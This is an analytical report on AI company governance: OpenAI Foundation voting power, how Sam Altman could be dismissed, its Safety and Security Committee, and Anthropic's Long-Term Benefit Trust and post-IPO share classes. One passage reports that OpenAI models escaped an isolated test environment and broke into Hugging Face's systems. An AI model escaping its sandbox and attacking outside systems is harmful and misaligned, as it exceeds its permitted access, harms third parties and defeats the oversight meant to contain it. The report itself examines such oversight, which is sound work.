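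Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this vote against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Removing a director over the Foundation's objection would be very hard if every ordinary share carries one vote and the threshold counts all shares. With the Foundation's 26% against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined 74% to reach two-thirds. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reported that Microsoft had about 27% after the restructuring. Without Microsoft, the remaining investors had about 47% and could not have reached two-thirds.

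The Foundation's stake has probably fallen since then. Stokel-Walker still gave it as 26% in November 2026, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the stake fell to 22.3% if investors received new shares for all of that money. In that case, the other shareholders would need about 86% of their own votes.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director whom it supports |
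|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Impossible |
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22.3% (possible level since March 2026) | 86% |
| 15% | 78% |
| None | 67% |

A stake of just over a third would have given the Foundation a veto. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the Foundation with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The size of the stake affects how well the company's directors are protected from investors, though critics mostly discussed it as a question of money for charity.

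Even if investors had enough votes, they could only remove directors. The Foundation would appoint the replacements and could choose people with the same views as the directors removed, so investors cannot use this vote to take over the board. They might still frighten a director who did not want to be voted out in public.

### How the Foundation would dismiss Sam Altman

The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's chief executive only through the company's board, where the 2025 bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the non-employee directors. Shopifreaks attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer was an expert witness for Musk's side in *Musk v. Altman* and testified on nonprofit governance, including directors' independence and relations between boards and chief executives.

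By September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them, including Altman, made up the whole board of OpenAI Group, and the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sat only on the Foundation's board. Altman was the only employee on either board, so eight of the Group's directors counted toward the two-thirds, and dismissing him took six of their votes. He therefore needed three allies to keep his job, whether or not his own vote counted. Schizer had calculated in May that he needed only two, but the company had since added two directors.

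If six of the company's eight non-employee directors want Altman to go, the company's board can dismiss him without the Foundation's help. If only four or five do, the Foundation can replace some of the directors who oppose dismissal. This takes a majority of the Foundation's own board, assuming a simple majority is enough. All eight directors have votes on that board, as do Kolter and Christiano. The table assumes that Kolter and Christiano favor dismissal and that each of the eight votes the same way on both boards.

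| Company's non-employee directors for dismissal | Votes on the Foundation's board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | The company's board can dismiss him on its own |
| 5 of 8 | 7 of 11 | The Foundation must first replace one opponent |
| 4 of 8 | 6 of 11 | The Foundation must first replace two opponents |
| 3 of 8 | 5 of 11 | He stays |

The Foundation's power to replace directors therefore decides the outcome only if four or five of the eight want to dismiss Altman. Three allies are enough to protect him from the company's board acting alone, but he needs five to be safe from the Foundation as well. Schizer was right that the new bylaw makes him harder to dismiss, but a determined majority of the Foundation can get around it by replacing directors.

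The Foundation would have to find the new directors quickly. It could not use Kolter, because California's memorandum bars the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) from the company's board, and moving Christiano there would leave the Foundation with too few directors of its own. Each new director would have to review the evidence before voting. The Foundation could instead remove two opponents and leave their seats empty, since four votes out of six are exactly two-thirds. But if Altman and his two remaining allies stayed away, four directors might be too few for a valid meeting, because empty seats can raise the number of directors who must attend.

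Keeping a removal secret would be harder than in 2023. Altman is a director of the Foundation, so he would normally get notice of its meetings. In 2023, four directors avoided giving notice by using written consent to expel two colleagues. If the Foundation has kept the same bylaws, six of its eleven directors could use written consent again, but they would have to expel the other five. One of the six would very likely warn somebody before they all agreed.

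Investors could not vote Altman back in if the directors dismissed him, but they also lacked that power in 2023, when the board dismissed him and reinstated him anyway. None of the 20 conditions gives the Foundation a way to keep staff, customers or computing power after a dismissal.

### Safety as the only consideration

Under OpenAI Group's charter, directors deciding on "safety and security issues" may consider only the mission, and not the "pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) usually have to balance such interests. Not For Private Gain considers this restriction the most important concession that the attorneys general won.

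If the rule covers dismissing a chief executive for hiding a danger, a director could not lawfully vote to keep him to protect the share price. But the charter does not define safety and security, as Bracy notes, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A director who wanted to keep Altman could argue that his dismissal was a personnel matter, to which the ordinary balancing of interests applies. Few people could bring the question before a court, so it would probably stay unresolved for some time.

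Even the strict rule lets directors consider money when it affects the mission. OpenAI needs investors to pay for its research, so a director could argue in good faith that a collapse in the company's value would harm the mission. OpenAI's executives made a similar argument to the board in 2023. But the rule bars directors from arguing simply that shareholders would lose too much.

The Foundation has money at stake too. If it owns 22.3% of the company, its shares are worth about $190 billion. If OpenAI's value fell by a fifth, the Foundation would lose $38 billion, more than the $25 billion it has promised for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its directors owe their duties to the mission, but they can reasonably see this money as a means of serving it. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than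 tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain takes this to mean a tenfold rise within 15 years, and argues that it rewards speed and could bias decisions about releasing models. OpenAI presents it as a benefit that the Foundation's resources grow with the company.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can also stop a model's release without dismissing anyone. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides, as Stokel-Walker explains. The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can overrule that decision and demand further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

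The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models. California's memorandum refers to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and to a board resolution from September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers. OpenAI has published neither document. The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors.

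Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice, and that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. This testimony is the best evidence that anyone at the Foundation uses its powers. Not For Private Gain called it encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The delays may have been short, and some may date from before the restructuring. As far as outsiders know, the committee has not yet had to insist, so its record does not show what would happen if Altman refused.

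Delaying a release is much easier than dismissing the chief executive. The committee can lift the delay once the company has fixed the problem, employees keep their leader and their shares, and nobody has to be accused of lying. A chief executive who expects the committee to stop an unsafe release also has less reason to attempt one. However, a delay is a poor remedy if the problem is the chief executive's honesty, because the committee would have to rely on the same person for information about the next model.

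On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing before release had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests weeks earlier but let the tests continue. OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

The decisions to continue and later resume testing were safety decisions, so in Not For Private Gain's view the directors' duty to consider only the mission applied to them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC took part in them or had heard about the earlier warning signs. Either it knew and let the tests go on, or its oversight of development depended on what employees thought worth passing on. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

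In August OpenAI slowed its training of new models and paused some of its work on one called Astra, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework then in force, from April 2025, had no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI promised to update it, resumed its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says the SSC had the final say on that release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety.

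The pause shows that OpenAI will slow down for safety even when this puts it at some disadvantage. But managers announced the pause, and it is unclear whether the committee asked for it. In October, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The attorneys general may know more, since they can ask about such things at their regular meetings, but neither they nor OpenAI publish what they discuss.

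### Paul Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations there.

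His views make him an unusual choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps companies could take. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by its "externally verifiable behavior and results".

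Christiano gives the committee another member who can question the company's technical claims and who has said publicly what worries him. If he resigned in protest, employees and regulators would notice. His vote matters less, because it is one of eleven on the Foundation's board. As the table of votes above shows, he and Kolter would need the support of four of the company's own directors to change the company's board.

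The appointment also met a deadline. Both attorneys general had required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the chair of the SSC serve only on the Foundation's board. In early September, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had not named one. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which on a strict reading could mean somebody who was already on the board in 2025. Delaware's text has no such limit, and Not For Private Gain did not read California's that way.

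### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company's board would be a strong check if different people sat on the two boards. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless", because they will not dismiss themselves for neglecting the mission. In that case the Class N shares mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, since the idea of giving the nonprofit special votes surfaced in 2025 as a defense against a takeover.

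According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in place before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI, although he was reportedly not taking equity in OpenAI Group itself. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers.

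Some of these ties are probably small compared with the directors' other wealth, and a customer may not gain from a reckless supplier. But all six directors would find a crisis at OpenAI inconvenient for reasons unrelated to its mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

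OpenAI has several answers. California's memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and Altman is the only director who is either. The company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests are a problem. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Foundation presented Christiano's appointment as a way to bring in people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

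The overlap also has an advantage, because the nine shared directors routinely see the company's accounts and plans. In 2023 the directors thought that Altman was not telling them enough, and a separate Foundation board that met a few times a year would know even less. But the shared directors are also responsible for the company, and by the time they learn about a problem they may already have approved the decision that caused it. Two directors without that responsibility are better than one, but they are too few to act by themselves.

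The Foundation's lack of staff may be a more practical weakness. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its charitable work, and by September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone oversaw the company full time. SSC members serve part time and have to supervise thousands of employees. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

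Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which makes sense to do at the company. But checking that research is a different job, and the Foundation is entitled to hire people for it. Under the memorandum, it can ask OpenAI Group for staff and for access to models and unpublished research, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Since most of that board also runs the company, a shortage of oversight staff is the directors' choice. Three or four engineers working for Kolter could tell him about a problem before the company's managers decided how to present it.

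OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Outsiders expected to learn more from the first report, due around the end of October 2026. The company had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the report what the SSC knew about the events before the Hugging Face attack, how often the committee had delayed a model, and what staff it had.

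### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the arrival of Vélez and Vince on the board with a possible debut in 2027. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

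Selling shares to the public does not in itself affect Class N. The Foundation keeps its power over the board until its directors give it up, and it would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to weaken that power. The company could sell shares with no vote on directors, or use its Class B stock, without affecting the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the SSC's contract will remain unchanged. This seems sensible because bankers often want to simplify a company's share classes before a sale, and most of the Foundation directors who would decide also sit on the board of the company raising the money.

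New shares would further reduce the Foundation's stake of 22% or 26%, so investors would need a smaller share of the other votes to remove a director. The vote could still become harder to win, because many small investors never vote. If the threshold counts all shares, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote to keep the director. With the Foundation at 15%, investors would need 78% of all other shares, and even a popular campaign would struggle to get that many.

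A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the duty to balance interests. While the company is private, shareholders need to own 2% of it to sue, which is about $17 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. Most of them would presumably complain that the directors had sacrificed too much profit, but a group that cared about safety could buy $2 million of shares and complain that the directors had given profit too much weight.

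Investors may also object to the two-thirds bylaw that protects Altman. Shopifreaks cites the shareholder advisory firm ISS, which found in 2024 that only a little over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules. Most governance organizations regard such rules as a way to entrench managers. Investors who dislike the bylaw for that reason would agree with safety advocates that Altman should be easier to dismiss, even if they wanted to be able to dismiss him for missing revenue targets.

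Bracy and her co-author want OpenAI to tell investors plainly that a charity could put its mission ahead of their returns. Their coalition of more than 50 organizations wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. A clear warning would also help the Foundation, because shareholders who bought knowing this would have less reason to feel cheated if the Foundation ever replaced the board. But OpenAI gave its early investors a similar warning, and many of them still pressed for Altman's return in November 2023.

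## Anthropic before its stock listing: a trust that elects directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elect and remove most of the company's directors. They are independent of its managers and investors and do not sit on its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine people sit both on the company's board and on the board that appoints its directors.

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic's leaders asked outside lawyers and scholars to look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 Anthropic announced the result, a trust under Delaware law whose purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

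### Trustees with no shares

Anthropic based its case for the Trust on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. Members of the public whom an AI company's models might harm cannot bargain with the company as its customers and suppliers can. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors are allowed to consider such people, but they still have more reason to please shareholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes and no interest in profits.

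Anthropic wanted the trustees to prepare for extreme events. For example, they could make sure that its leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of caring above all about being first to market. The company did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It noted that the board selects and oversees the chief executive, but gave no example of a dismissal.

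The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. They own no Anthropic shares and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, describe a duty to consider the views of the directors and the chief executive, but no veto for either.

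Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly reconsider whether they should stay. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but a trustee who wants to confront the chief executive also has to keep the other trustees' support each year.

### From one seat to a majority

The Trust's special Class T shares gave it the right to elect one, then two, then three of the five directors as the company reached certain dates or raised certain sums. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while checks matter more as its effects on society grow. When Anthropic created the Class T shares, it also gave its newer investors a board seat.

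The last stage was due by May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, the Trust was to gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November, two and a half years before the deadline.

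The trustees were much slower to use these rights. They were supposed to elect their first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the technology executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By then the trustees had been entitled to a majority for about 17 months, and the board had grown to seven seats, with the Trust filling four.

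Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. Their majority had lasted a matter of weeks.

### How shareholders could override the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and built in ways to change it. The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The shareholders could also override the trustees by a supermajority, a right Anthropic called a "failsafe".

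The drafters reasonably worried that five people who choose their own successors could turn out to be incompetent or start using the company for their own ends, and that without a failsafe nobody could vote them out. Investors would hesitate to put billions of dollars into such a company. But if investors could easily abolish the Trust, it would be useless in a conflict between safety and profit, the situation Anthropic created it for. The drafters compromised by making an override harder over time, as Anthropic learned how well the Trust worked and built more powerful models.

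Anthropic did not publish the size of the supermajorities, so the AI Lab Watch blogger bought a copy of the company's charter from the State of Delaware. Under the charter, shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers either in a single vote of all the voting shares or by winning separate votes among the founders, the earliest investors (who held Series A preferred shares) and the later investors.

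| Votes needed to override the Trust | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single vote:** all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |

The Trust's shares and non-voting preferred shares did not count. Under the later rules, shareholders with a little over 15% of the votes could defeat the single vote. The separate votes could succeed only with most of the founders' shares. If Anthropic's seven co-founders held equal numbers of voting shares, any two of them could have blocked the separate votes from November 2025, because they would have held 29% of the founders' votes. Before then, four co-founders would have been needed to block them.

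In a dispute over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the effect of the failsafe might have depended on the company's other founders, although critics usually describe it as a weapon for investors. Amodei is a co-founder, as is his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the other founders sided with him, they and the investors could have used the separate votes to keep him in his job. If the founders sided with the trustees, investors would have needed 85% of all votes, which they could not have reached if the founders held more than 15%.

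Until November 2025, the separate votes required only a simple majority of each group. The blogger found this odd, because Anthropic had referred to "sufficiently large supermajorities".

Changing these parts of the charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. When the Trust had elected only one director, the other four could outvote that director. Once it had elected two, they could block a change, and on a full board of seven any two directors could do so. However, the Trust's directors owe their duties to the company and might decide that an override was in its interest. It is also unclear whether shareholders needed the board's approval to change the trust agreement, the separate document that sets out how the Trust works. Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts share one set of amendment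 procedures, but Anthropic had not published the agreement.

### Was the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which the same blogger wrote before reading the charter, argues that the public evidence was consistent with trustees who would lose their powers as soon as they did something shareholders disliked. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to override them. The shareholders would not have to vote, because trustees who expected to lose would avoid a fight. The blogger also took Anthropic's secrecy as a bad sign, since publishing a few percentages would do the company little harm unless they were embarrassing.

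One reader objected that a power with legal and political limits is still a power. The reader would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from putting safety ahead of their returns, for instance by a simple majority vote, and thought the chance of this was less than 5%. Another commenter cited OpenAI in reply, whose board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but was, in this commenter's view, effectively powerless.

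The two sides then disagreed about what had happened at OpenAI. The reader thought Altman's dismissal could have lasted if a few details had been different, and cited prediction markets as evidence. In the days after November 17, 2023, bettors often put the odds of his quick return well below 50%. One reply was that the odds reflected only what bettors knew, and that the board might have been certain to lose because of Microsoft's position or some other fact not yet public.

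This reply is right about the markets, but it does not show that the board was bound to lose. OpenAI's case is a better guide to how much the failsafe mattered. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, yet Altman returned within five days. Anthropic's investors and employees could also threaten to withhold money or leave, without first collecting 85% of the votes. Even without the failsafe, Anthropic's trustees would have faced most of the danger that defeated OpenAI's board. The failsafe added a lawful way to make the defeat permanent by ending the trustees' power over the board.

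Another reader suggested that Anthropic may also have had a different reason for secrecy: the details might make the Trust look strong, and the company did not want customers or investors to fear a crisis like OpenAI's. One reply was that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence, and another was that major investors presumably knew the terms already.

Later documents settled several of these concerns. The charter set thresholds much higher than a simple majority of all votes. After trying to work out who owned the shares, the blogger tentatively called these thresholds "super reasonable". It later became public that neither Amazon nor Google held voting shares. The blogger had also worried that the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the Trust. An independent adviser told the blogger that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees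 break the rules, but the blogger had not checked this.

There is also better evidence now that the Trust's basic power is real. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators on October 26 before selling shares to the public, says that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. This is stronger evidence than an announcement on a website because investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement.

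Anthropic's trust agreement and a voting agreement were still private in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the latest charter. The Trust appears to have signed the voting agreement, which could limit whom it may elect. Anthropic had amended its charter in September, and loops found no clause there that let other shareholders override the trustees, but presumed that the trust agreement still contained one. Under the charter, even converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) had described a paper that preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but stressed that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

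### From AI safety to public life

Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew AI risk well. Christiano is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and Matheny ran RAND, a research institute that advises governments. Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the Trust, and Kanika Bahl led organizations working on health and poverty in developing countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity connected with the effective altruism movement. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. By June 2024, the Trust had not replaced either of them.

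By late October 2026, Shah was the only original trustee left. The other trustees were Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment on October 21 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty. Unlike Christiano, none of the four had made a career in AI safety research.

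This change has advantages. A former central banker who has managed a financial crisis may be more willing than a researcher to confront a famous chief executive, and employees and politicians would probably take his reasons seriously. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and can recognize weak evidence. But trustees without experience in AI safety are more likely to miss a gap in a technical report or accept a manager's assurance that a worrying test result does not matter.

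Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had held the vacant seat. When he joined the Trust, Anthropic quoted Shah's praise for his background in law, governance and international affairs. He left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient toward the company as a trustee. But Anthropic presents its trustees as financially disinterested, and a trustee who might later want an executive job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the person who could offer it. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove that incentive.

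### The directors they chose

The trustees have mostly elected people who have run large organizations. Besides Narasimhan, they chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and, it seems, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who worked in the first Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) notes that he played a key part in taking General Motors public. Anthropic's announcement did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops inferred that the Trust had, because other shareholders had filled all the remaining seats.

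| Who elects the seat | Director in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Common shareholders | Daniela Amodei, president |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings |
| The Trust | Chris Liddell |
| The Trust | Vas Narasimhan |
| The Trust | Vacant since May 2026 |

The three directors elected by the Trust have their own reputations and do not depend on Anthropic for a career, so they can more easily vote against Amodei. Narasimhan also comes from an industry that must satisfy regulators before it can sell a product. He and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee by late October, and Hastings was the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. None of the three is an AI researcher, so they would need help from Anthropic's staff or outside experts to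 judge whether a model is dangerous.

### What the trustees know

On paper, the trustees have good access to information. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The right to resources could matter as much as the right to information, because the trustees could use it to get their own technical advisers.

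Anthropic gives the trustees some information without being asked. Before releasing a model, it sends them its reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. It consults them about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling such capabilities. It must also notify them before taking certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. For a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes, the 2024 charter gave them five calendar days to react, which is enough time to call the directors but hardly enough to find and elect new ones.

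All of these reports come from the company. If Amodei or his staff left out a problem, the trustees would learn of it only if an employee told them or they already suspected enough to ask the right question. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023, when much of their evidence consisted of screenshots from one executive.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, was the kind of decision the trustees advise on. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later defended Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of competing in ways that push rivals toward safer practices, by saying that the company had held Mythos back for four months. If the trustees pressed for caution, they did so with a chief executive who was willing to defend it in public, so the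 case does not show what would happen if they wanted to hold back a model and he wanted to release it.

The trustees also comment publicly once a year, at the end of Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026). As of October 2026, they were not known to have removed any director or sought to dismiss a chief executive. They may never have had cause to, but Amodei has no past case from which to judge how much it would take to make them act.

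### Three votes against three

One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so its side had three of the six directors. If a vote is tied, Anthropic's charter gives an extra vote to a chief executive who is also a director, as Amodei is. But he cannot use it on a matter where he has a conflict of interest.

A motion to dismiss Amodei would surely count as such a matter, since his own job would be at stake, but this would not help the Trust much. The rule described by loops takes away only his extra vote, so he could apparently still cast his ordinary one. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan voted to dismiss him and the other three directors, including Amodei, voted against, the motion would fail on a tie even without the extra vote. If he abstained, it would pass by three votes to two.

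The tie-break is more useful to the chief executive when he wants the board to approve something. If the Trust's three directors opposed the release of a model and the other three supported it, Amodei could break the tie in favor of release, unless the others could show that he had a conflict. Owning shares that might rise in value would probably not count as a conflict, since every other shareholder would gain in the same way. But if the board tied on a motion to end an investigation into his own conduct, the conflict rule would deny him the extra vote and the investigation would continue.

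Until Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, the Trust's directors might not have been able to dismiss Dario Amodei on their own, even with all their seats filled. Earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, to be approved by either the director elected by the preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the directors. The Trust's directors would have fallen short of that threshold with three seats out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%). Such agreements often cover hiring and firing executives. If Anthropic's did, the Trust's directors would have needed the support of Razavi or one of the Amodeis. The rule is no longer in the charter, but loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gives their director some powers.

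The trustees could break the deadlock by electing a fourth director, and they don't need anyone's permission to fill the seat. Their four directors could then outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. But a director who joined during a dispute would know the company far less well than one elected in June.

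## Anthropic since its stock listing: the trust, the founders and the employees

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale held alongside it, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The Trust still elects four of the seven directors. But a new charter gives the founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, and employees can now have the last word on one of the Trust's four seats. Critics expect life as a public company to test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, as reported by McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

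### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give Dario Amodei and six co-founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's October registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the resulting structure, which has five classes of common stock.

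| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
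| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but together they make up only about a tenth of the company, so without the Class F share the founders would have far less say. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control.

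Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, more than all the founders combined, but neither has a general vote. The seven companies in the private sale, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also received only Class N shares. They can put pressure on Anthropic in other ways, since most sell it chips or computing power and some have agreed to finance it.

### How the founders vote their share

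The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

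A majority of the members decides how to vote the share. If there is no majority, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares, so the other shareholders in effect decide. Six or four members can tie on a yes-or-no question, but seven can tie only if somebody abstains. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been members for 90 days.

Until then, each departure leaves the share with fewer people. The table assumes that every member counts equally and that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, stay and vote together.

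| Founders remaining | Votes needed for a majority | What the Amodeis need |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Two allies |
| 6 | 4 | Two allies |
| 5 | 3 | One ally |
| 4 | 3 | One ally (they can force a tie alone) |
| 3 | 2 | Nobody else |

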